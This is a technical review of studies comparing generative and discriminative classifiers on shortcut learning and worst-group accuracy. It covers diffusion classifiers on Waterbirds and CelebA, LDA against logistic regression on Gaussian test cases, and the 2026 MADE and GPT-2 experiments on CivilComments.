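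Good images aren't necessary for good classification. One early version of the model already had a class-balanced accuracy of 90% on CelebA, though the faces it generated had obvious flaws. If any generative classifier were changed to output random static 99% of the time, whatever the class, almost all its samples would be worthless. With equally common classes, its predictions would still be the same, because the change shrinks p(x|y) by the same factor for every class and then adds the same amount to each, which preserves their ranking.

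The loss on held-out images was a better guide to accuracy than how the generated samples looked. On CelebA, accuracy rose as this loss fell. On Waterbirds, the loss eventually rose again because of overfitting, and accuracy dropped. Practitioners can track this loss without knowing anything about groups or shortcuts.

### Against methods that know the groups

Li and colleagues describe their results as state of the art. That is true among models trained from scratch without group labels, but published results from methods that use group labels are higher. The best known of these methods is group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), from the paper by Sagawa and colleagues that introduced *Waterbirds*. It minimizes the loss of the group with the highest loss, rather than the average loss.

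Group DRO barely helps a network that fits every training photograph, because the loss is then close to zero in all groups. Sagawa and colleagues therefore kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly, either by penalizing large weights much more strongly or by stopping training early. The table gives average accuracy first and worst-group accuracy second. All rows except the last are for a pre-trained ResNet-50.

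| Method | Group labels in training | *Waterbirds* | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 97.3% / 60.0% | 94.8% / 41.1% |
| Group DRO, default penalty | Yes | 97.4% / 76.9% | 94.7% / 41.1% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | Yes | 96.6% / 84.6% | 93.5% / 86.7% |
| Group DRO, early stopping | Yes | 93.2% / 86.0% | 91.8% / 88.3% |
| Generative classifier | No | 96.8% / 79.4% | 91.2% / 69.4% |

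On Waterbirds, the generative classifier came within 6.6 points of the best group DRO result without using any prior knowledge that backgrounds were a problem. On CelebA, it fell 18.9 points short, at about the same average accuracy. Someone who knows the shortcut and can label the groups should use that knowledge. The generative classifier is more interesting when the shortcut is unknown, as at the new hospital in Camelyon17.

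All four losses that Puli and colleagues tested in 2023 also gave higher worst-group accuracy than the generative classifier on CelebA and CivilComments, even when the settings were chosen using class labels and no group labels. Their carefully tuned ordinary training came within a percentage point of the generative classifier's accuracy on CivilComments. The setups differ, so these results don't rank the methods exactly, but they suggest that Li and colleagues could have used stronger discriminative baselines.

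### The computation needed for each image

Training took fairly little computation. Each diffusion model trained for about three days on one graphics card, and the language model for up to two. The diffusion models need much more computation than a ResNet to classify an image. For *Waterbirds*, CelebA and Camelyon17, they use 100 noise draws for each of two classes, so each image takes 200 runs of the network, while a ResNet needs one. FMoW has more classes, so Li and colleagues used 100 draws per class and then another 400 for each of the five most promising classes, which adds 2,000 runs per image. They call the computation required by diffusion classifiers "impractically high" at present.

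Generative training also makes some common techniques harder to use. Mixup, for example, trains a discriminative network on blends of two images with blended labels. Li and colleagues consider it unclear how to use Mixup with a generative classifier, which models what each class looks like.

### Results on other data

In an appendix, Li and colleagues report results for two more datasets, Living-17 and Entity-30, from the BREEDS collection. Living-17 has 17 classes of animals, and Entity-30 has 30 broader classes. The training and test photographs show different subtypes of each class. For example, a model might learn "bear" from some species and be tested on others. The difficulty doesn't come from a single planted shortcut, as it does in *Waterbirds*. On both datasets, the diffusion classifiers had higher OOD accuracy than discriminative models with the same ID accuracy. The difference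 was small on Living-17 and larger on Entity-30. The discriminative results came from the original BREEDS paper and included models trained with stronger image augmentation or adversarial training, so the generative advantage wasn't limited to plain ResNets. However, the generative and discriminative models were trained with different procedures.

Hospitals and scanners leave many traces in medical images, which makes these images an obvious place to look for replications. Stanley, Forkert and Wilms (2025) examined synthetic brain images in *Does a diffusion-based generative classifier avoid shortcut learning in medical image analysis?*, a six-page paper they call an initial investigation. Kasa and colleagues (2026) cite it, along with work by Li and colleagues and by Jaini and colleagues, as a source of the growing belief that generative classifiers are less susceptible to shortcuts.

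Synthetic scans let researchers choose the shortcut, which is useful because nobody can be sure of finding every difference between two groups of patients in real scans. Stanley and colleagues had earlier developed SimBA, a program that creates artificial brain scans with a chosen bias. It adds the bias by deforming the shape of the brain in realistic ways, according to *A Neuroimaging Simulation Framework for Developing and Evaluating Causal AI* (2026). Success on artificial scans is only a first step, because real shortcuts may be subtler than a planted deformation and there may be many at once.

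In *Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty*, Favero, Saremi and colleagues found diffusion models competitive with discriminative classifiers on two ordinary medical datasets, CheXpert chest X-rays and ISIC photographs of possible skin cancers. This held for both large pre-trained models and models trained from scratch. Competitive accuracy on such data removes one objection to using diffusion models, but it is not evidence that they are robust to distribution shift.

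The result has not held up as well for text. Kasa and colleagues (2026) found the opposite order on CivilComments, where the purely generative model did worse on the worst group than the discriminative one at every model size.

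## How shortcut and noise strength decide which family does better

Researchers can't vary the strength of the shortcut in a real benchmark while keeping everything else the same. Li and colleagues therefore also compared the two families on the Gaussian test case described earlier, with LDA as the generative classifier and logistic regression as the discriminative one. As before, σ is the spread of the core feature, B is the size of the shortcut, and the shortcut agrees with the label 90% of the time (ρ = 0.9). Each family does better under some conditions, and the test case is simple enough to calculate why.

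### A precise core feature and a noisy one

In the first experiment, σ was 0.15, the noise variance was 0.36 and there were 1,026 features. Li and colleagues varied the number of training examples and repeated each run with 25 random seeds. LDA and logistic regression had similar ID accuracy, but LDA did much better on the minority groups, where its accuracy was practically the same as on the majority. With as few as 16 training examples, LDA gave the shortcut almost no weight compared with the core feature. Logistic regression gave the shortcut significant weight until the training set reached thousands of examples, and it also put more weight on the noise features than LDA did.

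They then raised σ from 0.15 to 0.6 and changed nothing else. LDA now did consistently worse than logistic regression, both ID and OOD.

The reversal follows from how LDA sets its weights. When features vary independently within each class, as they do here, LDA weights each one by approximately the difference between its class means divided by its variance. A typical core value adds 1/σ² to the score for the correct class, while the shortcut adds or subtracts 2.2 regardless of σ (derived below). The core feature adds 44.4 when σ = 0.15, twenty times as much as the shortcut, but only 2.8 when σ = 0.6.

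Li and colleagues conclude that generative classifiers rely more on "consistently predictive features". That describes LDA well if consistency means little variation within a class, but this kind of consistency is a weaker guide to which feature is right more often. At σ = 0.6, the core feature alone is right 95.2% of the time and the shortcut alone 90%, yet LDA gives them almost equal influence.

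### Maps of shortcut size against noise

To see how the other properties matter, Li and colleagues trained both methods on 32 examples with 1,024 features and drew maps of the results. Each map has a fixed σ, with B along one axis and the noise variance along the other. The color of each point indicates which method did better ID and which did better OOD. They call these maps generalization phase diagrams, after the diagrams that show whether a substance is solid, liquid or gas at a given temperature and pressure. Four combinations are possible:

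| Better ID | Better OOD | Where this happens |
|---|---|---|
| LDA | LDA | Mostly at high noise variance |
| Logistic regression | Logistic regression | At low noise variance |
| Logistic regression | LDA | At moderate noise variance, if the shortcut is strong enough |
| LDA | Logistic regression | Almost nowhere |

Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to how logistic regression uses the noise. When noise variance is high, training examples are easy to memorize, consistent with the earlier estimate of the required weight size, so logistic regression overfits and does badly everywhere. When variance is low, memorizing is hard and logistic regression has to use the core feature. At intermediate variance, it relies on a strong shortcut, which helps ID accuracy but hurts accuracy on the minority group. LDA uses both the shortcut and the noise more as σ increases from one map to the next.

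They also placed the five benchmarks from their main experiments on these maps. Waterbirds and FMoW are in the region where the generative classifier is better both ID and OOD, and CelebA and CivilComments are in the region where it is better only OOD. They put Camelyon17 on the border between those regions because they consider the two classifiers' ID accuracies on it similar, although the generative classifier's was about three points higher.

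The placements describe results that were already known. Li and colleagues didn't measure B or the noise variance in these datasets, and they say both are hard to translate to real images or text. So the maps don't predict which method will win on a new dataset. A placement can also change with the choice of discriminative model. On *Waterbirds*, the pre-trained ResNet-50 from Sagawa and colleagues had slightly higher average accuracy than the generative classifier but did much worse on the worst group. If the averages are comparable, using that model would move *Waterbirds* into the same region as CelebA.

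### The limit with unlimited data

The maps show results for 32 examples. The result is quite different with unlimited data, and we can calculate it exactly. Let m = 2ρ − 1, so m = 0.8 when the shortcut agrees with the label 90% of the time.

1. Within a class, the shortcut equals B times the label with probability ρ and −B times the label otherwise. Its mean is therefore mB times the label, and its variance is B²(1 − m²).
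2. LDA's weights are proportional to 1/σ² for the core feature and m/(B(1 − m²)) for the shortcut. The noise features have equal means in both classes, so their weights are zero.
3. In a minority example, the shortcut equals −B times the label. Multiplying by the weight cancels B, and the shortcut takes m/(1 − m²) away from the score of the correct class.
4. LDA therefore classifies a minority example correctly when its core value, multiplied by the label, exceeds σ² × m/(1 − m²).

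Logistic regression converges to the true log odds given by Bayes' rule, because they are linear in the features and it can represent them exactly. The core feature contributes 2/σ² times its value to the log odds, and the shortcut contributes log(ρ/(1 − ρ)), or log 9, in favor of the class it indicates. Dividing the log odds by two, to match the scale of the LDA score, gives the condition that the core value times the label must exceed σ² × artanh(m). For m = 0.8, artanh(m) = ½ log((1 + m)/(1 − m)) is 1.10, while m/(1 − m²) is 2.22.

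The table gives the results for σ = 0.6 and ρ = 0.9.

| Classifier | Core value a minority example must exceed | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | 0.80 | 99.9% | 63.1% | 96.2% |
| Logistic regression | 0.40 | 99.0% | 84.3% | 97.5% |
| Core feature alone | 0 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.2% |

Neither B nor the noise variance appears in these results. Both affect the comparison only when data are limited. With infinite data, a map of the comparison over B and the noise variance would be the same color everywhere.

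LDA always leans on the shortcut more than logistic regression does, as long as the shortcut is right more than half the time but not always. The two quantities expand into the series m + m³ + m⁵ + … for LDA and m + m³/3 + m⁵/5 + … for logistic regression, and every term after the first is larger for LDA. The gap widens quickly as the shortcut becomes more reliable:

| How often the shortcut agrees with the label | Minority accuracy of LDA at σ = 0.6 | Minority accuracy of logistic regression at σ = 0.6 | σ at which LDA's minority accuracy falls to 50% | σ at which that of logistic regression does |
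|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 91.6% | 92.1% | 1.45 | 1.54 |
| 90% | 63.1% | 84.3% | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 95% | 12.0% | 78.3% | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| 99% | about 0% | 61.3% | 0.20 | 0.66 |

With a shortcut as reliable as the background in *Waterbirds* (95%), LDA would get only 12% of the minority right.

LDA does worse because it models the shortcut as Gaussian, when the shortcut takes only two values. Under the Gaussian assumption, a shortcut value of +B favors the positive class by odds of 85 to 1, but the true odds are 9 to 1. A generative classifier that modeled the shortcut as two-valued would use the correct odds and converge to the same rule as logistic regression. So the calculation is evidence against LDA on this kind of data, not against generative classifiers in general.

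Ng and Jordan's first proposition implies that logistic regression can't do worse on average here. It doesn't imply better accuracy on the minority, though logistic regression has that too in this case. But the classifier with the best ID accuracy still uses the shortcut. Compared with using the core feature alone, it is 10.9 points less accurate on the minority and 3.8 points more accurate on the majority, which is nine times as large. More training data of the same kind won't change this tradeoff.

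At σ = 0.15, both thresholds are close to zero (0.05 for LDA and 0.02 for logistic regression), and all three classifiers get more than 99.99% of both groups right. LDA's large lead on the minority in Li and colleagues' first experiment is therefore an effect of having few examples and many features. Limited data continues to affect logistic regression at any realistic sample size, because the core feature has the wrong sign so rarely that it separates the classes in the training set perfectly. Training then moves toward the max-margin solution instead of the limit calculated here.

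### Bickel and Levina on too many features

LDA's success with so few examples is surprising, because statisticians know it as a method that fails when features outnumber examples. With 1,024 features, its covariance matrix has 524,800 separate entries. The deviations of 32 examples from their two class means span at most 30 directions, so the estimated matrix has zero variance in at least 994 directions. LDA needs the inverse of this matrix, which would require dividing by those zero variances, so the matrix is singular and has no inverse.

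A common workaround is the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, which inverts the matrix within the 30 directions and ignores the rest. Bickel and Levina (2004) proved in *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives* that if the number of features grows faster than the number of examples, the worst-case error of this version of LDA tends to 50%, which is no better than guessing. The worst case is taken over all pairs of Gaussian classes that lie at least a fixed distance apart and whose covariance matrix is well behaved.

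The proof assumes that all features are independent and have the same variance, so the examples span random directions. On average, n of these directions out of p capture only a fraction n/p of the squared distance between the class means, so the distance itself shrinks by a factor of about √(n/p). LDA can't use the part of the difference between the means that lies outside those directions.

With 30 directions out of 1,024, the factor is 0.17. If the features of the test case are on a common scale, the class means are 13.6 within-class standard deviations apart at σ = 0.15. LDA can use about 2.3 of these, which limits its accuracy to roughly 88%. At σ = 0.6 the means are only 4.3 standard deviations apart, and LDA can use 0.73, which limits its accuracy to about 64%. LDA's good result at σ = 0.15 therefore doesn't contradict the theorem, because the classes are so far apart that LDA can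 lose most of the distance and still classify fairly well.

*Fast rate of convergence in high dimensional linear discriminant analysis* (Girard, 2009) gives a lower bound on how far the error must exceed the lowest possible error when there are more features than examples. The bound applies even to a learner that knows the exact class means and only has to estimate the covariance matrix. For classes one standard deviation apart, 32 examples and 1,024 features, the error must be at least 39.7%, which is 8.8 percentage points above the lowest possible error of 30.9%. The bound shrinks very fast as the classes move apart and is practically zero at the distances in Li and colleagues' experiments.

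The problem fades gradually as the number of examples grows past the number of features. According to *On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis* (2017), estimating the covariance matrix multiplies the usable distance by √(1 − y), where y is the number of features divided by the number of examples. With 2,048 examples and 1,024 features, LDA can use about 71% of the distance.

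*High Dimensional Binary Classification under Label Shift* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) derives the error of pseudo-inverse LDA, including the effect of estimating the means, both when there are fewer features than examples and when there are more. The figures in the table come from applying the paper's formula for balanced classes to the test case, with 1,024 features on a common scale. They are approximate because the formula assumes Gaussian features and the shortcut is not quite Gaussian.

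| Training examples | Average accuracy of LDA at σ = 0.15 | Average accuracy of LDA at σ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 82% | 55% |
| 128 | 98% | 66% |
| 512 | over 99.9% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 85% | 61% |
| 2,048 | over 99.9% | 92% |

Accuracy falls as the number of examples approaches the number of features, reaching 50% when the two are equal. Cheng and colleagues explain that the estimated covariance matrix is then badly conditioned. The estimated variance in some directions is close to zero by chance, and dividing by it magnifies small errors. With fewer examples, the nonzero variances are further from zero, which makes the inverse more stable. The same peak in error occurs in other methods when they fit as many parameters as they have examples.

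The σ = 0.6 column also suggests a second reason for the reversal in Li and colleagues' experiment. With 32 examples, LDA's accuracy is close to chance in both groups. LDA relies too much on the shortcut, and it has also lost most of the information about the core feature.

### Naive Bayes and feature selection

The second part of Bickel and Levina's theorem is more favorable to a different generative classifier, naive Bayes, which ignores correlations and so never has to invert a singular matrix. If the logarithm of the number of features is small compared with the number of examples, the worst-case error of naive Bayes approaches a limit that depends on K, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. K is 1 when the features are uncorrelated and grows as correlations get stronger. For classes four standard deviations apart, the limit is 2.3%, the lowest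 possible error, when K = 1. It rises to 12.5% when K = 10 and 24% when K = 30. Bickel and Levina suggest a K of roughly 30 for a set of leukemia data, but note that naive Bayes still did much better than LDA on those data.

In Li and colleagues' test case, K is exactly 1. By a rough calculation, naive Bayes trained on 32 examples at σ = 0.15 would classify more than 99.9% of both groups correctly, compared with about 80% for LDA. At σ = 0.6, chance differences in the noise features would obscure much of the core feature, and naive Bayes would classify about 80% of the majority correctly but only 54% of the minority. Fan and Fan proved that, with enough features, this accumulation of noise can make even naive Bayes no better than guessing.

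Li and colleagues considered naive Bayes but rejected it because they wanted the common linear generative classifier with the weakest inductive bias. Unlike naive Bayes, LDA gives equivalent results on rotated data. This is a fair reason, since naive Bayes would have benefited from an assumption that happens to be true of their artificial data. But it makes the borders on their maps specific to LDA. A map for naive Bayes at σ = 0.15 would have hardly any region where logistic regression is clearly better.

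Correlated features can reverse the order again. Wang, Cao and Miao (2012), in *Optimal feature selection for sparse linear discriminant analysis*, simulated 200 examples with 800 features, where every pair of features had a correlation of 0.5. Naive Bayes had an error rate of 36.0%. Selecting a few important features and then applying LDA to them reduced it to 22.0%, close to the 18.7% possible with full knowledge of the distributions. Feature selection would also help in the shortcut test case, because only two of the 1,024 features are related to the label. But one of those two is the shortcut, and it would usually be selected because it correlates strongly with the label in training.

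### How the covariance matrix was inverted

Li and colleagues write LDA's weights as the inverse covariance matrix times the difference between the class means. The matrix was singular for every map, but they don't say what they used in place of the inverse. The choice could change the results completely. Gaynanova, Booth and Wells (2013), in *Supervised Classification Using Sparse Fisher's LDA*, point out that Bickel and Levina's argument depends on the pseudo-inverse and doesn't carry over to other estimates of the covariance matrix, such as one that blends it with a diagonal matrix to make it invertible.

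One can apply the pseudo-inverse to the features as they are, or first divide each feature by its standard deviation within the classes. This rescaling doesn't affect the predictions when the matrix has a true inverse, but when the matrix is singular, it changes which directions the training examples span. On the original scale, the core feature varies so little within each class that these directions have only a small component along it, and a large shortcut dominates them.

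The table compares both versions with logistic regression for 32 examples, three of them in the minority, with 1,024 features and σ = 0.15. Each cell gives majority accuracy, then minority accuracy. These are rough calculations that treat the noise vectors of different examples as perpendicular and assume logistic regression reaches the max-margin solution.

| B | Noise variance | Logistic regression | LDA, original features | LDA, rescaled features |
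|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 82% / 80% |
| 1 | 0.36 | 81% / 54% | 53% / 48% | 82% / 80% |
| 10 | 0.36 | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 82% / 80% |
| 1 | 4 | 53% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 82% / 80% |

On the original features, LDA either follows the shortcut or guesses once the noise is substantial, which is the opposite of what Li and colleagues found. The rescaled version fits their results well. At a noise variance of 0.36 and B = 1, rescaled LDA has about the same average accuracy as logistic regression and is much more accurate on the minority. Raising σ to 0.6 at the same point reduces its accuracy to about 56% on the majority and 51% on the minority, while logistic regression stays near 80% and 54%, so the order reverses as it did in their experiment. The rows of the table also fall in the right regions of the map. Logistic regression does better on both measures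 at low noise, and LDA does better on both at high noise. In between, with a large shortcut, logistic regression does better ID (90% on average) but worse OOD. Li and colleagues therefore probably used rescaling or something with a similar effect.

If they did, rescaling would remove any effect of B and the noise variance on LDA, so its accuracy would be the same at every point on a map and all the borders would come from changes in logistic regression. In the table, more noise at B = 1 lowers logistic regression's accuracy in both groups, while a larger shortcut raises its accuracy on the majority and lowers it on the minority. Standard LDA gives equivalent results when the data are rotated, which led Li and colleagues to prefer it to naive Bayes, but the rescaled version does not. With more features than examples, LDA also needs a further assumption, which comes from how the covariance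 matrix is inverted.

If logistic regression also received features divided by their within-class standard deviations, it would get more than 99.9% of both groups right with 32 examples and σ = 0.15, well above LDA. Dividing by the overall standard deviation, as is more usual, would give only about 62% on the majority and 51% on the minority. The advantage therefore seems to come from knowing how little the core feature varies within each class. Estimating that spread is part of modeling p(x|y), so the rescaling is a small piece of generative modeling, which supports Li and colleagues' general idea. The full covariance matrix does not help here, and LDA loses most of its accuracy by estimating it.

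### The argument from unlimited shortcuts and noise

Li and colleagues acknowledge that neither method is uniformly better in the test case and remark that there is "no free lunch". This describes their maps, which cover one narrow family of problems, and doesn't depend on Wolpert's theorem about the average over all problems. They add that B and the noise variance are "unbounded above", and that generative classifiers should do comparatively better as shortcuts or noise get stronger. This could suggest that generative classifiers are better in most cases, since the region that favors them has no upper limit.

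The calculations above support the trend for noise at B = 1, where rescaled LDA's accuracy stays constant while logistic regression's declines. For the shortcut, they support it only for OOD accuracy. When B rises from 1 to 10 at a noise variance of 0.36, logistic regression's minority accuracy falls from 54% to almost zero, but its average accuracy rises from about 78% to 90%, so LDA does worse relative to logistic regression on ID accuracy. Li and colleagues base the remark on their simulations and don't prove it. The trend would also fail for pseudo-inverse LDA on the original features, which relies on a large shortcut as much as logistic regression does.

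The gain is also limited. At a noise variance of 0.36 and B = 10, logistic regression gets almost every minority example wrong, so a larger shortcut can't make it worse. As the noise grows, logistic regression falls to chance accuracy, so LDA's lead can't exceed the gap between its accuracy and 50%. That gap is about 30 points at σ = 0.15, but at σ = 0.6 it is only a few points on the majority and less than one on the minority, because LDA is nearly guessing too.

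The standard deviation of the core feature, σ, also has no upper bound, and raising it favors logistic regression at the point where the two methods were level on average. If the unbounded range of B counts in favor of generative classifiers, the unbounded range of σ should count against them. The noise variance can also get arbitrarily close to zero. On a logarithmic axis, the low-noise region, where logistic regression is better at σ = 0.15, therefore extends without limit just as the high-noise region does, so which region looks larger depends on the scale of the axis.

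B and the noise variance also depend partly on the choice of units, because they are measured relative to the core feature's distance from zero, which is fixed at 1. If an ornithologist records bill length in millimeters instead of centimeters, its values become ten times as large relative to every other feature. For logistic regression, this moves the dataset to another place on the map, even though the birds are the same. A neural network complicates this further because it learns its own features, and their sizes change during training.

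A large region of a map may not contain a large share of real problems. Estimating how often generative classifiers should win requires knowing how often each combination of σ, B, ρ, noise variance and training set size occurs in practice. A hospital's scans might combine a strong scanner artifact with a precise sign of disease, which would suit a method like LDA when there are few patients. The sign could just as easily be faint and variable, and the same method would then rely more on the artifact.

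## 2026: experiments in which generative classifiers rely on shortcuts more

The main evidence against the robustness of generative classifiers comes from a paper that Kasa and colleagues presented at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In all their experiments, the purely generative classifier did worse on the worst group than the discriminative one. They criticized earlier studies, including that of Li and colleagues, for mostly using images and for comparing models that differed in architecture and size as well as in training objective. They therefore began with artificial data, where they could match the models closely, and then turned to text.

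### Two networks of almost equal size

The artificial data follow the Gaussian test case, again with a shortcut that agrees with the label 90% of the time. As in Sagawa and colleagues' original version, the shortcut varies around two values instead of exactly matching one of them. The main configuration has only two noise features, for a total of four features.

The discriminative model is an ordinary network with two hidden layers of 128 units and 17,410 parameters. The generative one is a MADE (masked autoencoder for distribution estimation) with the same hidden layers and 18,440 parameters. For each feature, the MADE takes the label and the features before it and outputs the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian. The product of the four densities is p(x|y), and Bayes' rule gives the class. Kasa and colleagues trained both networks with the same optimizer and stopped each one when its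 accuracy on held-out data had not improved for 50 passes through the data.

The discriminative network learned an almost straight boundary that followed the core feature. MADE learned a curved boundary that favored the majority groups, and it failed completely on test data without the shortcut. The discriminative network also had higher overall and worst-group accuracy at every training set size. As the number of noise features rose from 2 to 64, MADE's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the discriminative network's fell only a little. A lack of parameters can't explain this, because MADE needs more outputs when there are more features and had 42,372 parameters with 64 noise features, compared with 25,346 for the discriminative network.

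A second comparison used two small transformers. The discriminative one could use all the features at once, while the generative one read them in order and, as before, modeled each one with a Gaussian. The discriminative model again had consistently higher worst-group accuracy.

Kasa and colleagues avoided the pair that Li and colleagues had used, LDA and logistic regression. LDA computes its weights directly from a formula that assumes Gaussian classes, whereas logistic regression finds its weights step by step. Comparing them therefore mixes the effect of the objective with that of the fitting method. This objection is fair, but both generative models in the new experiments still make the Gaussian assumption for every feature.

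### One Gaussian for two peaks

Within each class, 90% of the shortcut's values lie around one point and 10% around the opposite point. If the two points are far enough apart, the distribution has two peaks, which a single Gaussian can't represent. A MADE can often represent complicated shapes by making later features depend on earlier ones, but the shortcut is independent of the other features within a class. So even with unlimited data, the best a MADE can do is fit a Gaussian with the right mean and variance, which leads to the same classification rule as LDA.

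A generative model that could represent both peaks would converge to the same p(y|x) as a flexible discriminative model, as in the population limit described earlier, so both would use the shortcut.

The table compares such a model with the best Gaussian fit, given unlimited data. The core feature has a mean of 0.75 in one class and −0.75 in the other, one of the settings Kasa and colleagues used. Its spread of 0.5 and the shortcut's peaks at +1 and −1 are illustrative choices. The core feature alone would classify 93% of examples correctly.

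| Spread around each peak | Minority accuracy with one Gaussian per feature | Minority accuracy with a correct model of either family |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 79% |
| 1 | 85% | 86% |

The wrong assumption lowers the generative classifier's score on the minority by 27 points when the peaks are narrow, but by almost nothing when they overlap heavily. The paper doesn't give the shortcut's position or spread, so it is hard to say how much of MADE's deficit comes from this assumption.

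The Gaussian assumption probably isn't the whole explanation, because MADE's behavior differs from that of the best Gaussian fit in three ways:

- The best fit has a straight boundary, but MADE's was curved.
- The best fit benefits greatly from a more precise core feature. With narrow peaks, halving the core feature's spread raises its minority accuracy from 51% to 99%. MADE was largely indifferent to the spread of the core feature relative to that of the shortcut.
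- Noise features should barely affect the best fit. With 1,000 training examples per class, estimation errors for 64 noise features would typically shift the log odds by about 0.5, while an average core value contributes 4.5.

MADE may therefore have fit the data poorly even given its own assumptions. If so, the experiment shows that a generative network can be harder to train than a discriminative one of the same size. This matters in practice, but it is a different claim from the one about objectives. Giving each output two Gaussians and reporting the likelihood of held-out data would help separate these explanations.

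### Different kinds of noise and strength

Li and colleagues found that noise mainly hurts the discriminative classifier, the opposite of Kasa and colleagues' result with MADE. But Li and colleagues increased the variance of about a thousand noise features and used only 32 training examples, so logistic regression could memorize every example. Kasa and colleagues instead increased the number of noise features, to at most 64. A linear classifier can't use that few noise features to memorize a much larger training set. A neural network still might, though stopping early makes this less likely.

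With so few features, the data are probably closer to the population limit, where LDA relies on the shortcut more than logistic regression does. The advantage that Li and colleagues found for LDA depends on having few examples and many features, so it shouldn't appear here.

Shortcut strength can also mean either the shortcut's size, B, or how often it agrees with the label. Li and colleagues expected generative classifiers to do comparatively better as B increases. Kasa and colleagues varied the agreement and found that generative classifiers did comparatively worse as it increased. Increasing agreement, unlike increasing B, makes the shortcut better evidence about the label. In the population limit, it also reduces LDA's minority accuracy more than logistic regression's. The expectation and the finding are therefore compatible.

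### Film reviews in two styles

For the first text experiment, Kasa and colleagues used SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote each sentence in either Gen Z slang or mock-Shakespearean English, keeping the sentiment. The training data ranged from a 50/50 split, where style and sentiment were uncorrelated, to a 90/10 split, where most positive reviews were in slang and most negative ones in Shakespearean English.

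The discriminative classifier was BERT, an encoder with about 110 million parameters, and the generative one was a label-first GPT-2 with about 137 million. At 90/10, GPT-2's accuracy on the worst group was near zero, while BERT's was about 27%. BERT did better at every correlation strength, and its lead grew as the correlation got stronger. The pattern was the same for smaller models and for different amounts of training data.

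Kasa and colleagues argue that if GPT-2 were simply bad at Shakespearean English, it would do poorly on positive and negative Shakespearean reviews alike. Its near-zero score on its worst group also suggests that it was following the style, since a model that couldn't understand the reviews would have to guess and would be right about half the time. BERT's 27% is also well below chance, so it relied heavily on style too.

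The overall accuracy is harder to interpret. Kasa and colleagues report about 90% for both models and state that they assigned styles at random in the test set. If the four combinations of style and sentiment were equally common, a model with near-zero accuracy on one of them couldn't exceed about 75% overall. The 90% probably comes from data with the same correlation between style and sentiment as the training set, where predicting sentiment from style alone gives exactly 90%.

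They argue that a generative classifier learns every regularity in the text, including style, so a review in the unusual style gets a low likelihood and is misclassified. But low likelihood alone doesn't explain the error, because the classifier compares the likelihood of the same text under both labels. At 90/10, the style favors the wrong label by 9 to 1, or 2.2 in log odds.

An imperfect model might count that evidence again with each slang word, as a poor image model can with each stretch of water. If 20 words each added 0.2 to the log odds, the style would contribute 6.2 instead of 2.2, making the odds about 490 to 1. A short review's sentiment could hardly outweigh that. Such overcounting would explain why a generative model relies on style more than the training data justify, but the experiment doesn't test for it.

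Kasa and colleagues acknowledge that BERT and GPT-2 also differ in architecture and pre-training, and they treat the text results as supporting evidence for their controlled comparison. They used only one random seed for the text models.

### A filter that never answers "toxic"

The last experiment used CivilComments. Kasa and colleagues trained models of three sizes from scratch and fine-tuned pre-trained ones. They tested BERT, the label-first GPT-2, and two pseudo-generative models (a label-last GPT-2 and a masked language model). Each cell shows average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy.

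| Classifier | 3.3 million parameters | 30.3 million | 120.4 million | Pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.6% / 38.1% | 91.7% / 43.3% | 91.9% / 42.2% | 93.0% / 44.8% |
| GPT-2, label first | 88.6% / 0.0% | 89.7% / 27.1% | 90.0% / 36.7% | 88.3% / 32.8% |
| GPT-2, label last | 89.3% / 3.8% | 91.6% / 52.9% | 92.1% / 54.0% | 92.5% / 40.6% |
| Masked language model | 88.6% / 0.0% | 92.3% / 48.3% | 92.1% / 44.2% | 92.5% / 50.0% |

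The purely generative model did worse than BERT at every size, although the gap shrank from 38.1 points to 5.5 among the models trained from scratch. Both pseudo-generative models did better than BERT at the two larger sizes.

In the first column, two different models have identical scores, including a weighted F1 of 0.833. A filter that labels every comment "not toxic" would be expected to get the same scores. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, counted 238,523 non-toxic comments among the 269,038 in the training set, or 88.7%. The test set comes from a random split of the same articles, so its share should be similar. If 88.6% of test comments are non-toxic, this filter has an accuracy of 88.6% and a weighted F1 of about 0.83.

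Kasa and colleagues describe the zero as a complete failure on the hardest demographic subgroup. More likely, the model missed every toxic comment, whichever identity the comment mentioned. If it gave the same answer for every comment, it can't have been relying on a shortcut.

Larger models can have a milder version of this problem. Suppose a filter's scores don't depend on identity and average +1 for toxic comments and −1 for harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both classes. A threshold of 0 labels 84% of each class correctly. Because only 11.3% of comments are toxic, a threshold of 1.03 minimizes total mistakes. This change raises average accuracy to 92% but lowers accuracy on toxic comments to 49%. Worst-group accuracy falls by 35 points, although the filter uses no shortcut and its scores haven't changed.

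Several studies of real discriminative models found large effects of this kind. *WILDS* (2020), the benchmark collection that includes this version of CivilComments, reports results for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Training on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments raised its worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 69.2% and lowered its average accuracy from 92.2% to 89.8%. Idrissi and colleagues used the same method with BERT and raised worst-group accuracy from 61.3% to 67.5%. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) also identifies class balancing as a major factor in improving worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments.

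Moving a trained model's decision threshold can raise its worst-group accuracy without retraining. In *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, Seo and Han (2024) did this by multiplying the model's class scores by constants, which they chose on validation data with group labels. On CivilComments, this raised the worst-group accuracy of an ordinarily trained model from 54.5% to 65.5%. It also reduced the lead of group DRO, which uses group labels in training, from 13.2 points to 3.3.

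The generative GPT-2 trailed BERT by 5.5 to 16.2 points at every size except the smallest. Differences in threshold could account for much of that gap, but the published figures don't show whether they do.

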